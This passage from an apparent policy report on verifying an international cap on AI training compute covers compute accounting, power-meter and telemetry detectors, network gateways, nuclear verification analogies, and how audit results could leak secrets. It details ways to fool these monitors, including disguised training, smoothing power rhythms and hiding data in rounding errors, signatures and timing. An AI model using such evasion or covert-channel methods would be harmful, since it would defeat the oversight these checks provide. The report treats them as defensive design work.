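| Where the secrets go | They stay in the prover's machines | Into machines that a rival supplied, on the prover's site or a neutral one | They stay inside the enclosure |
| Whom each side must trust | Chip makers and their governments | Its own cluster, and the guards and shielding around all of them | The joint design, or its own half of a duplicated one, and the factory inspectors |

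*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the April 2026 study of 20 mechanisms, sorts them into four levels of readiness. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have working systems or prototypes. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research, and those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype. The rest are speculative. Physical inspection is the only verification mechanism rated currently deployable. Attestation that builds on commercial products is near-term, while attestation that could withstand a state that possesses the chips requires R&D, as do guarantee processors. The study does not rate trusted clusters separately from proof of training, which also requires R&D.

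The study's rating of existing chip features may already be too low. The study marks them down mainly because they could not protect work spread over several AI chips, but Asad and Grunseid have since measured protected work running across eight. The objection that a rival controls the keys is as strong as before.

The study also argues that hardware doesn't have to prevent tampering, as long as tampering leaves evidence. A state with a good laboratory could open and modify one chip, but doing this to thousands is implausible, so the greater danger is a backdoor added during design or manufacturing. This is reassuring for the 20,000 chips that do the training, but much less so for an audit cluster, where an attacker might need to alter only one small computer. Cankaya's plan therefore depends heavily on guards and on comparing several machines.

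A treaty in the next few years should use trusted clusters to determine whether a replay passes, because they are the only option in which neither side has to trust the other's chips. Attestation could add a check on the prover's own machines, many of which will support it anyway. An attacker would then have to defeat two systems with different weaknesses. Guarantee processors are worth developing now because they could later provide records that do not come from the prover.

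Nobody has yet built Cankaya's complete system, even on a small scale. A first version would need only a few racks, some optical parts and a modest training run. The same trial could test both this version and replay, with an extra team trying to smuggle the weights out.

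## Finding computation that was never declared

If a trusted cluster replayed all 10,000 segments of the example run and every one matched, the verifier would know how the prover trained that model, but nothing about a second model that the prover trained on other chips. A prover who intends to break the treaty will therefore probably do it outside the declared runs.

### Adding up the chips' time

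In known data centres, the verifier can look for undeclared work through compute accounting. It works out how much the chips could have done, and the prover has to explain nearly all of it. If nothing is missing,

chips × seconds × peak speed × efficiency = declared operations

Efficiency is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful operations. Suppose the chips in the example have a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second. They sustained 4×10^14, so their efficiency was 40%. At that rate, 20,000 chips working for 87 days did 6×10^25 FLOP, as declared.

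The verifier can establish the number of chips and the time fairly easily. Baker and colleagues suggest electricity meters on the supply to each server, protected by seals and cameras. Efficiency is much harder to establish because it ranges from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the skill of the engineers. For training, around 50% is common. If the prover reached 50% but reported 40%, the declared run would take only 70 of the 87 days, leaving 17 days for other work. The table shows how much hidden work this allows in the example and for a company with ten times the chips and declared work.

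| Real efficiency (declared: 40%) | Days the declared work needs | Hidden FLOP, 20,000 chips | Hidden FLOP, 200,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 87 | None | None |
| 45% | 77 | 7.5×10^24 | 7.5×10^25 |
| 50% | 70 | 1.5×10^25 | 1.5×10^26 |
| 60% | 58 | 3×10^25 | 3×10^26 |

With an error of ten percentage points, the owner of 20,000 chips would need 19 months to complete a hidden run at the treaty's cap of 10^26 FLOP. The owner of 200,000 chips could do it in 58 days.

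If the verifier assumed that the prover worked as efficiently as anybody can, an honest prover whose efficiency was only 40% would fail to account for a fifth of its chips' time. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such a prover reach the assumed efficiency, but acknowledge that this would transfer technology, which rivals may not like. They also suggest estimating the number of operations from physical measurements such as power, or checking that each chip's power use and network traffic match what the declared work should produce.

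### Counting operations with a power meter

Every operation uses energy, so a power meter might help count operations. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how well this would work on Nvidia's A100 chip. They assumed a perfect meter and a prover that did the declared work but might have done more, then asked how much extra work could fit within the energy an honest run might have used.

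The difficulty is that the energy per operation varied about 25-fold in their measurements, from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Most of the variation came from the number format, but the values being multiplied also changed the energy by a factor of almost two. Even if the verifier knows that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, each operation could have used anywhere from 1.1 to 2.2 picojoules.

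If the declared work averages 1.3×10^14 operations a second, or 42% of the chip's peak speed in the declared format, it might draw anything from 144 to 288 watts. The power the chip uses for things other than computing could vary by another 41 watts. That leaves about 184 watts that an auditor could not attribute from the meter reading. The least energy-intensive extra operations that Kimpson and colleagues measured used 0.51 picojoules each, so 184 watts could power 3.6×10^14 hidden operations a second. This is 116% of the chip's peak in the declared format, which is possible because the chip is faster in simpler formats.

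The 116% figure is a worst case and somewhat artificial, since the operations that used the least energy multiplied zeros and would not train anything. But in an actual test, runs did hidden work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity while using the same energy as a run with no hidden work.

Re-running the declared work would lower the limit from 116% to 34%, if the energy measured on the verifier's chips carried over closely to the prover's. The verifier would also need to know the prover's chip clock speed, which no available method provides. Without it, the limit stays near 100%. The lowest figure, 5.9%, also assumes that the hidden work uses at least as much energy as the language-model computations tested, and that the chip was already warmed up.

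If the 5.9% figure held across 200,000 of the chips in the example, a large company could still hide about 9×10^25 operations in 87 days, just under the cap. Kimpson and colleagues tested only one chip model, though, and they have no version of the calculation for a whole data centre. Power meters alone cannot yet show whether a company has declared all its computation.

### Readings from the chips

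A verifier may not need an exact count if it can tell that a chip is training when it should be doing something else. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tries to do this with nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Software collects them once a second without slowing the chip, and they reveal nothing directly about the weights or data.

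The two researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models, totaling about 117 chip-hours. The runs included ordinary training, inference, scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and disguised training. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, and wrongly flagged about 3% of the periods without training. On undisguised work, it was more than 99% accurate even for a chip model that was not in the data it learned from.

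The researchers then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier. It always caught disguises it had already seen, and detection averaged 92% for those it had not. Detection fell to between 43% and 87% for the hardest disguises, which were designed by someone who had studied an earlier version of the classifier. When disguised training was spread over several chips, which is closer to what treaty inspectors would be looking for, the classifier caught at least 99.6% of it. These tests used no more than eight chips.

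Rahman and Tajdari describe an evader who has studied the classifier as a disaster scenario, such as a developer stealing it from the regulator. Under a treaty with openly inspectable software, this would be normal, because the prover would have a copy from the start. The 99.6% figure may be too optimistic, because it comes from disguises designed without that knowledge.

The tests also did not check whether the readings were genuine. A prover who controls the machine can replace them with readings from an innocent run unless the hardware signs them, and signing brings back the problems of attestation. Unsigned readings are useful only for monitoring companies that rent chips from somebody else, or for deciding where to look more closely.

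### Fingerprinting the network traffic

Network devices can collect evidence without relying on the prover's chips. The design in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* puts a gateway on every cable between the data centre and the outside world.

As in Cankaya's plan for audit clusters, the verifier receives only hashes of the traffic, and a trusted cluster later checks a random sample against the declared work. If the prover has misreported one record in a thousand, checking 3,200 records gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, regardless of the total amount of traffic.

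The gateway also tries to remove hidden messages. It overwrites the parts of each packet's address information that a sender can choose freely, using random numbers that both sides helped generate. It also sends packets on a fixed schedule so their timing carries no signal.

This would stop a prover from getting the results of a secret run out of the building, but the prover could still train a model in secret and use it on the same site, as long as its output didn't have to leave through the gateway. Some information could also leak out. Replays have to tolerate small rounding differences, so a dishonest prover could hide about 0.1 bits in each token of its ordinary replies. For 20,000 chips that each write 2,000 tokens a second, that is 4 megabits a second, enough to send out the example model's 400 gigabytes in just over nine days. Exact replay would prevent most of this leakage.

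The design also assumes that data can leave only through the cables, so guards would have to look for hidden radios and disks in people's pockets. Nobody has built the gateway yet. Its designers expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

Taps on the links between chips could reveal training, because chips in a large run exchange data at every step. But Baker and colleagues point out that manufacturers often package these links with the chips, so tapping all of them would require redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the data centre.

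### The rhythm of a training run

The power use of a large training run rises and falls in a rhythm, because the chips draw a lot of power while they calculate and less while they exchange results and wait for each other. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) designed software that looks for this rhythm in the power supply of a whole data centre. The rhythm drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so the software uses a method from sonar that follows a faint tone as its pitch changes.

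The meter can be fairly simple. It has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. In simulations where the operator was not hiding anything, the software detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

Kimpson and colleagues tried eight kinds of evasion, and only one seriously weakened detection. The most effective version hid training in 73% of five-minute windows, but over a full day the software still caught 87% of these runs. Monitoring for longer would have caught few of the rest, because nearly all of them looked too much like legitimate work for the test ever to flag them.

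However, in a small experiment, this form of evasion needed 93% more compute to train a model to the same standard. For the example run, that would mean 1.16×10^26 FLOP and 168 days on the same chips. This is a deterrent if the result holds for large models, but the experiment used a model with only 30 million parameters.

The power data also came from a simulation, because operators of large data centres keep their measurements secret. The simulated runs took roughly one step a second. The example run takes one every 7.5 seconds, which is slower than any rhythm the software searched for. The verifier could search for slower rhythms, but would then have to analyse longer stretches of readings.

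The software detects any regular cycle in power use, whether or not training causes it. Processing a large batch of documents with a finished model might produce one, and so might a chip's own power controls. Some data centres may install batteries to smooth their demand on the grid, in which case the meter would have to sit between the batteries and the chips.

### Listening to a single GPU

A sensor closer to the chip picks up much more detail. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 GPU (most AI chips are GPUs) and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip trained and ran a small model.

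Most earlier detectors learned from labelled examples of training. One of these, by Gargiulo and Kulp, reached 97% accuracy but detected only 48–88% of training under the hardest disguise in its main test. Kimpson's monitor needed no examples of cheating, because it learned only what the declared work looked like and flagged anything else.

On the test day, Kimpson hid 188 complete episodes of training, lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes, among ordinary inference. The monitor detected all 188, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, though none of the evasions was tuned to defeat it.

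The monitor learns from recordings of declared work, and these are its weak point. With one faulty set of recordings, it missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on declared work, so it appeared to work perfectly. The verifier therefore has to supervise the recording and occasionally run some known training as a test. The working monitor flagged all of this training, and the faulty one flagged 0.17%. Some subtler faults would pass the test, because a monitor can flag obvious training and still miss well-hidden training.

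Someone also has to record every kind of work the prover declares. Kimpson used one model with 168 million parameters, and the declared work was reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle. A commercial data centre may serve dozens of models to millions of people, and nobody has tested the method under those conditions. The experiments on telemetry, data-centre power and supply current also did not include reinforcement learning, the kind of training most easily mistaken for inference.

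### A thousand false alarms an hour

Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, monitoring 10,000 GPUs would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour, or 27,000 a day. The telemetry classifier would do no better, because it wrongly flags 3% of periods without training. At any moment, about 300 of 10,000 GPUs that were not training would appear to be.

A rate based on one alarm is very uncertain. If alarms occur at random, one in 8.8 hours gives a 95% confidence interval of about 30 to 6,300 alarms an hour across 10,000 GPUs. The alarm also came during the 8.35 hours when the GPU was idle. The test day included only 28 minutes of declared inference, with no alarms. According to Kimpson, the true rate during inference could still be as high as 6.3 an hour per GPU, which would be 63,000 an hour across 10,000 GPUs.

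A better estimate of the false-alarm rate requires more hours of honest work. If no alarm occurs in n hours, the true rate is probably below 3/n per hour. To show that 10,000 GPUs would raise less than one false alarm a day, testers would need 720,000 GPU-hours without an alarm. A data centre of that size could provide them in three days, but testers would have to fit 10,000 probes.

Pooling alarms across chips would help a lot, because a treaty would cover runs on thousands of them. 10,000 GPUs would raise about 1,100 false alarms an hour, or about 19 a minute, and very rarely more than 40 a minute. A hidden run on 1,000 of those GPUs would set off hundreds of alarms within seconds, so the verifier could ignore anything below 100 a minute. A prover might keep a run small enough to stay under that limit, but 80 of the chips in the example would need about a century to reach the cap.

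This reasoning assumes that false alarms on different chips are unrelated, but they will often be related. A software update or a sudden rush of customers can change the work on thousands of chips in the same minute. In one of Kimpson's tests, a monitor based on a single recording session flagged 29% of the same declared work when it ran on other days. Across 10,000 GPUs, that kind of error would look like a very large hidden run.

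The verifier can also combine evidence over time. With a 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute window, an innocent data centre would produce about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues instead keep a running score that starts at 1. They rank each window against 5,000 others from simulated data centres without a large training run. A window that just makes the top 1% for suspiciousness multiplies the score by 5, while a typical one multiplies it by about 0.7. The software raises an alarm only when the score passes 1,000, which takes five such windows in a row, or more if ordinary ones fall between them. It raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run. In a real data centre, innocent activity that looks suspicious might persist for weeks and steadily raise the score, so the verifier would have to set the threshold using records from that site.

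### Secret data centres

Like the auditing software, these sensors are no use in a data centre that the verifier does not know about, or against a run spread over many small undeclared sites.

One way to look for such sites is to track chips. Shavit's scheme includes a registry of chip owners. Baker and colleagues would also track each chip's location until it is destroyed, and check a random sample. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and has secretly moved 20,000 of them, enough for the example run. If inspectors ask to see 150 chips chosen at random, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. But a secret data centre could use chips that never entered the register, including the many that already have no known owner.

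A large data centre is also conspicuous. If each chip and its share of the cooling draw 1.5 kilowatts, 20,000 chips need 30 megawatts. Satellites can photograph the construction and the heat from the site, and suppliers of specialised equipment have sales records. Inspectors can use these clues to decide where to go. A determined state could build underground or under water, but Baker and colleagues observe that few companies know how to build underwater data centres, so hiring one would mean more people who could reveal the project.

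Staff who witness undeclared computation may be the best evidence of it. Published contributor lists have 287 names for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, and they probably leave out most of the people who built and maintained the data centres. Inspectors could interview staff and look for inconsistencies. To protect whistleblowers, Baker and colleagues suggest that companies regularly send relevant employees to an office that the verifier has secured, so that a visit does not identify anyone as an informer. A state could respond by using a small, closely watched team, which will get easier as AI takes over more of the work.

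National intelligence agencies can search without the prover's cooperation, by intercepting communications, breaking into computers or recruiting informers. But the agencies may be reluctant to reveal how they found something, which makes it harder to convince other countries.

Combining several weak sources can give a reasonable chance of detection. If chip tracking, satellites, whistleblowers and intelligence each had a 30% chance of exposing a secret data centre, and their failures were unrelated, together they would have a 76% chance. But a state that is good at evading one of them is probably good at evading the others, so the real figure would be lower. Chip tracking should start first, even before a treaty, because every unregistered chip that leaves a factory adds to the number that inspectors may never find.

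## Limiting what the treaty parties learn

Auditing software has to examine a secret and report one fact about it to a rival. Nuclear inspectors verifying a limit on warheads face a similar problem, because they need to tell real warheads from fakes without learning how the real ones are built. Past treaties avoided the problem because the United States and Russia counted warheads indirectly, through the missiles, submarines and bombers that carried them (Yan and Glaser, *Nuclear Warhead Verification*, 2015).

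### Red and green lights

An information barrier is a device or procedure that measures something secret and releases only an agreed result. In *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), Norway and the United Kingdom describe one they designed together. A detector records gamma rays from a sealed container, and a program compares them with the declared material. The device shows a green light if the material is there and a red light if it is missing or there is too little of it. The device then deletes its measurements.

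Norway and Britain each built a copy of the device, and both copies worked in a 2009 exercise in which Norway played a nuclear power, Britain sent the inspectors, and radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), written by the two governments, reports that a later version could confirm in the laboratory that plutonium was weapons-grade by testing whether the ratio of two isotopes exceeded an agreed threshold. The governments still called it a research tool.

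A threshold test of this kind is called an attribute test. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston) points out its weakness, which is that the host knows exactly how much material it can remove without detection. A template test instead compares each object with a reference warhead. The American weapons plant Pantex has used one since 1994 to identify plutonium cores in their containers. A successor to that system needs only 16 numbers per object, according to *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020). But somebody first has to show that the reference is a real warhead, because if it is an empty box, every other empty box will match it.

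The barrier also has to be trustworthy, which is difficult if it contains chips with millions of parts too small to X-ray. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a barrier built from about 500 ordinary electronic components, with no software or digital chips. It counts the neutrons that pass through an object at two energies, one that uranium-235 absorbs strongly and one that it does not. The ratio of the counts was 0.37 for highly enriched uranium and 0.48 for a fake made of depleted uranium, a difference far too large to be chance. Only 15 of the components carry the raw signal. A uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam stops inspectors from working out the design from the counts.

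### Comparing warheads without measuring them

According to *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017), an ideal test of an honest host's warhead would reveal only whether the warhead was genuine. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a way to do this without recording the warhead's secrets.

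They had earlier explained the idea with marbles. Alice wants to show Bob that two bags contain the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob checks nine pairs. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair, and Bob counts the marbles in each bucket. If the totals match, the bags held the same number, but Bob cannot tell how many marbles came from the bags.

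For warheads, the host preloads each detector with the negative of the expected image. Suppose a real warhead lets 300 neutrons reach one spot and 450 reach another. The host preloads 700 counts at the first spot and 550 at the second, so a real warhead brings both to 1,000 and the inspector sees a uniform image, apart from random noise. The inspector chooses at the last minute which preloaded detector to use on which object, so a host who prepared one of them to match a fake would risk being caught. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) demonstrated key parts of the method experimentally.

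*Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues for Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, found that the secrecy depends on the test going well. Any image that is not uniform reveals part of the preload, which is the warhead's image in negative. If the neutron source never switched on, the inspector would see the whole preload. Slight misalignments could also gradually reveal the design over many successful tests.

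No treaty has adopted any of these systems. Kowitt and colleagues note that no state has even tried to verify warhead dismantlement under an agreement with another state. The closest success came on a simpler task, when inspectors used a neutron detector to tell the SS-20 missile from the SS-25. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) attributes the limits of nuclear verification mainly to politics, though the available technology mattered too.

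### Where software differs

A compute cap is an attribute test, and it has the usual weakness that the prover knows exactly how close to 10^26 FLOP it can go. A list of approved models is a template test. It is easier than the nuclear version because two hashes either match or don't, whereas the output of the neutron source in the experiment by Kowitt and colleagues could vary by more than 15% in a day. But a new training run has no template, because nobody has done it before.

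A warhead emits radiation regardless of what its owner declares, whereas a training record consists of files that the prover wrote. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* stresses that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check independently. An information barrier can protect a training record as well as it protects a warhead's secrets, but a passing result means little unless the audit also includes commitments, replay and a search for undeclared work.

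Leaked model weights would also do more damage than a leaked warhead design. A rival with the design would still need plutonium and a factory, while a rival with stolen weights could run the model immediately on any suitable chips.

The device that releases the result has a much easier job than the machine that replays training, which nobody can build from 500 ordinary components. The release device only has to pass on one of three signals at a set time, so both sides could build it from parts large enough to X-ray. They could also use a rule that Kowitt and colleagues recommend for inspection equipment, in which the inspectors supply several identical copies and the host takes all but two apart. If two of ten copies have been doctored, the chance that the host takes neither of them apart is about 2%.

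### Designing the result

The audit result needs five fields. The table shows a careless version for the example run and a safer one.

| Field | Careless version | Safer version |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Run 14 used less than 10^26 FLOP | Every declared run is within the cap |
| Result | 300 of 300 segments matched | Pass |
| Time | 03:12 on 14 March 2027 | Week 11 of 2027 |
| Site | Name of the data centre | Commitment to the list of sites covered |
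| Signature | Key belonging to one audit machine | One key for the whole country |

If the software reported a separate result for each run, a rival could learn how many models the developer was training. The software can instead test every run and report one combined result. It should also report on every claim in the treaty each time, even if there is nothing to test. Otherwise, the first report on a claim about runs above 10^25 FLOP would reveal that such a run existed.

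If the auditor replays 3% of segments and reports the result as "300 of 300", the treaty parties can work out that the record has about 10,000 segments. If they also know that each segment covers 100 steps, they can work out that training took about a million steps. If the auditor instead reports "pass", they learn only that the prover has kept to the rule.

If the software reported when each run began and ended, a rival could estimate how much compute the run used and would know when to expect a new model. For example, suppose the two reports came 87 days apart, and the rival knew that the site had 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second. Assuming an efficiency of 30–50%, the rival could estimate the run at 4.5×10^25 to 7.5×10^25 FLOP.

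Delaying a report hides what its date would reveal about the training run, but the same chips do another 6×10^25 FLOP in 90 days, so a quarterly report could arrive long after a run had broken the cap. A fixed weekly schedule is better. If the software sends the same kind of message every Monday at noon, whether or not anyone is training, the date reveals nothing about the run, and the chips can do only about 5% of the cap between reports.

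Naming the site in an audit result would show spies and saboteurs where a state trains its best models. The verifier already knows where the declared data centres are, but not what each one does. A single combined result for all of them hides this, but the verifier then couldn't tell which site had failed. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a prototype that uses commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to check limits on warheads without revealing sensitive operational data. An audit result could similarly contain a commitment to the list of sites and their individual results, which the prover would open only if the combined result was a failure.

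If each audit machine signed its results with its own key, a rival could count the machines and see which were busy. A single national key avoids this, but it needs better protection because a thief could use it to sign results for every site.

These precautions are useless if the same facts leak in another way. A prover that sent a commitment after every 100 steps would reveal when the run started, how fast it went and when it was interrupted. It should instead send one 32-byte hash every midnight, covering whatever it recorded that day, even if it recorded nothing. Power readings are harder to deal with, because the methods used to find hidden training can also reveal when declared training takes place and how long each step lasts. Software inside the barrier should therefore compare the readings with the declarations and release only the outcome. It cannot hide what a satellite can see,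 such as the heat from a busy data centre.

### How much can yes-or-no answers leak?

A yes-or-no answer contains at most one bit. If the auditing software gave a thousand such answers a day, the most it could leak would be

1,000 × 365 = 365,000 bits a year, or about 46 kilobytes

The example model's weights take up 400 gigabytes, or 3.2×10^12 bits, so leaking them this way would take almost nine million years. Adding the third possible result, "could not finish", raises the limit to 1.6 bits per answer, or 72 kilobytes a year, and leaking the weights would still take more than five million years.

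This calculation is reassuring about the weights but not about smaller secrets. The proposed limit for a training program's update rule was 10,000 characters, or about 10 kilobytes. At a thousand answers a day, corrupted software could leak a new method of that length in under three months.

Even software that works as agreed can reveal a lot if the verifier chooses the questions. Suppose a rival knows only that a run used between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP. It asks whether the total is above 10^25, then asks about the middle of whichever half remains, and so on. Nine answers are enough to find the total to within 1%. The parties should therefore fix the thresholds in the signed settings and forbid the verifier from testing the same claim again with a different number.

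A single bit can be more useful to a rival than everything else the software reveals. A company deciding whether to spend billions on a new training method would want to know whether the market leader uses it. If a treaty had a special rule for runs that used the method, and the software reported only when the rule applied, the first report on the leader's runs would reveal that it does. By comparison, 46 kilobytes of random weights would be useless to the company. Before signing, each state should consider what a rival could do with each possible answer, as well as how many answers there will be.

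Harack thinks verifiers may need secret tests, but these make it difficult to limit what the treaty parties learn, because the prover cannot tell what a hidden test is checking. A test might check whether the model can complete a sentence from a confidential document, and success would suggest that the developer had trained on it. A neutral panel could read the tests in advance, and the software could combine all the test results into one.

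### Hidden signals

The calculation so far counts only the bits that everyone can see. In 1978, the United States was considering a plan to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The messages needed digital signatures that the Soviets could check and the Americans could not forge. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) recounts the discovery that these signatures could also carry hidden information. Ten bits are enough to identify one silo in 1,000. The first hidden channels carried only a couple of bits, but by 1998 some common signature methods could hide a couple of hundred.

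The same weakness affects an AI audit. SLH-DSA, the hash-based signature method that seemed a natural choice for the training record, includes in each signature a string of 16 to 32 bytes that a dishonest signer can choose freely. The verifier might have arranged for the audit machine to hide pieces of the prover's secrets there, and a 32-byte string can hold 256 bits, far more than the audit's answer. The best defence is to have the result signed by a separate device that receives only the finished result and never the weights or code, so that it has no secrets to hide in the signature.

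A machine that could send its result in any of 1,000 different milliseconds could convey about ten bits through the timing alone. The release device should therefore hold every result until the scheduled time and send it in a message of fixed length.

A corrupted machine might crash whenever a certain bit of the weights was 1, so a "could not finish" result would reveal that bit to the treaty parties. Repeating the audit on an independently built machine would usually expose this, because the software is deterministic and both machines should give the same result.

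The parties can also limit how often the software sends unusual results. Suppose it sends one result a week, and the parties replace the audit machines after three results other than "pass" in a year. There are then only 182,209 possible sequences of results in a year, so a corrupted machine could convey less than 18 bits. To use that capacity fully, it would have to send three results other than "pass", each of which would draw the parties' attention.

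The prover can also send a signal by failing a test deliberately. Marleau and colleagues note that this could serve as a threat or keep others guessing, and mention that Saddam Hussein said he wanted his neighbours to believe he had nuclear weapons. A government might similarly want its rivals to suspect that it had a forbidden model. No program can tell whether a failure was deliberate, so a failure has to carry the same consequences either way.

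### When the result reveals too little

*Verification for International AI Governance* calls the conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some AI agreements. Most of the precautions above favour security, and an audit can favour it too much.

Norway and Britain tried this in 2010, at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. The hosts had instructions to put security first, so they withheld the building plans and would not discuss how the warhead containers were made. As a result, the Norwegian inspectors could not judge whether the seals would work or whether the hosts could fool the radiation detector. Neither side cheated, but the inspectors left without a clear idea of what the building was for.

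Auditing software that reported only "fail" would cause similar confusion. Suppose that one prover in 100 falsifies 1% of its segments, and that replaying 300 segments catches such a prover 95% of the time. Suppose also that a faulty chip miscalculates one segment in every honest run, which gives each honest prover a 3% chance of failing. An audit of 100 provers would then produce about one correct accusation and three false ones, so only about a quarter of the "fail" results would come from cheating.

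With one extra bit, the software could report whether one segment had failed or several. An honest run with a single bad segment cannot produce several failures, but a prover who falsified 1% of the run would produce them about 80% of the time. Several failures would therefore be strong evidence of cheating, unless a common cause, such as a faulty software update, had affected many segments.

The software should also report the type of failure, using two more bits to distinguish four cases: missing data, a hash that does not match, a replay that gives a different result, and a genuine record that breaks the rule. A faulty chip can explain a different replay result but not a genuine record that breaks the rule. The software would release these details only after a failure, so a prover who passed would reveal nothing extra.

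A bare "pass" can also mislead, because the software would pass an empty record. Similarly, a template test, which compares items with a reference, would accept empty boxes if the reference was empty too. The parties could regularly run the software on invented records that break the rules in known ways, to check that it still fails them. These records contain no secrets, so both sides could examine the results in full.

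Norway and Britain also recommend asking why each piece of information is secret, since states could safely share some of it with each other. For an AI treaty, the information they share might include the layout of the audit area, the types of chip in each data centre and the dates of planned maintenance. Inspectors need such facts to judge whether a result is plausible, and none of them would help a rival train a better model.

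## Handling alarms and putting the system into service

Suppose the trusted cluster replays a segment of the example run and gets different weights from the ones the prover committed to. The prover may have cheated, or something may have broken. The treaty has to specify in advance how to find out which happened and who may order each step, because governments that already suspect each other are unlikely to agree on a procedure.

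Four explanations are plausible:

- A chip miscalculated, either during training or in the trusted cluster.
- A software update changed the order in which the replay adds numbers.
- The prover's engineers lowered the learning rate partway through the segment and recorded the change a day late.
- The prover did some training that it did not declare and faked the record to cover the gap.

### From a repeated test to a referral

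The audit machines should repeat the replay automatically. Each repeat takes about four hours on 1,000 chips, so there is time to try a second cluster and the previous version of the software before Monday's report. If the second cluster reproduces the committed weights, the first cluster was faulty and the alarm ends. If the replay does not match the record only when run on the new version of the software, the likely cause is a bug, and engineers from both sides fix it under the rules for joint updates.

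If every replay gives the same result and it doesn't match the commitment, the problem is in the record. The software reports the failure, and the prover gets, say, three days to explain it. The explanation goes into the trusted cluster, so the verifier does not see the prover's methods. If the explanation is a change that the prover failed to declare, such as a lower learning rate, it is easy to test, provided that replay is exact. The cluster repeats the segment with the lower rate and checks whether the result now matches the commitment. A faulty chip is harder to confirm, because it may never make the same error again and a dishonest prover could keep one to use as an excuse.

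The treaty should then require more segments to be replayed, without a vote. Suppose again that one prover in 100 falsifies 1% of its segments, and that every honest run contains one segment spoiled by a faulty chip. A single failure among 300 replays then leaves about a 5% chance that the prover cheated. If another 300 replays all succeed, the chance falls to about 0.25%. If one of them fails, a single chip error cannot explain both failures.

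Those extra replays would occupy 1,000 chips for 52 days, so the parties might start with 80 replays, which would take two weeks and have a 55% chance of finding another false segment if 1% are false. Finding no others in either sample would not clear a prover who needed only one false segment, so the software also has to run the test for jumps on the segment that failed.

If the failure remains unexplained, the head of the auditing body decides whether to question staff. Inspectors would separately interview the engineers who were on duty, asking when the run stopped, who restarted it and what they changed. An honest account should agree with the maintenance logs. The prover's representative could object to a question about secret methods, but could not answer for an engineer.

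Inspectors visit the site next. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a technical secretariat, governed jointly by the United States and China, that would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and request "managed access" when the evidence suggested a breach. Under managed access, the host may cover equipment that is irrelevant to the question. Here, the inspectors would count chips, examine the seals on the power meters and test the chip that the prover blames. The secretariat could order the visit, but the host could still refuse entry, so a refusal would have to count as a failed check.

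Only governments can decide whether the evidence amounts to a breach and what to do about it. They would have less to argue about under Daley's secretariat, because the parties would already have agreed what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences are. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* starts with diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans, then allows countries to disrupt a dangerous AI project by other means. Temporarily halting the chips concerned would be a more proportionate response to one bad segment.

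No test will remove all the remaining doubt, so somebody has to decide how much is acceptable. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government would accept, not figures from seismologists. The talks failed, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. An AI treaty could similarly end up covering only what is easy to check.

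### If the prover switches the software off

Panda and McKeon note that a state can break its obligations to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian, just by refusing to submit to the agency's safeguards. Similarly, the rule here is that a missing audit result counts as a failed check. But a power cut would also stop the software, so the prover should have a little time to explain a missing result.

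The time allowed for resolving an alarm depends on the number of chips. The 20,000 chips in the example would need 145 days to complete a new run at the cap, while 200,000 would need only two weeks. At the smaller site, the treaty might allow a day for an explanation and a week to restore the software. At the larger one, the software would have to be restored in about two days, and inspectors should already be nearby. If the time ran out, the secretariat would declare the check failed without waiting for either government's consent.

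This produces a warning but does not stop the chips. In December 2002, North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and cameras from its reactor site and expelled the inspectors. The world knew within days, but North Korea still tested a nuclear weapon less than four years later.

### Who should run the audits?

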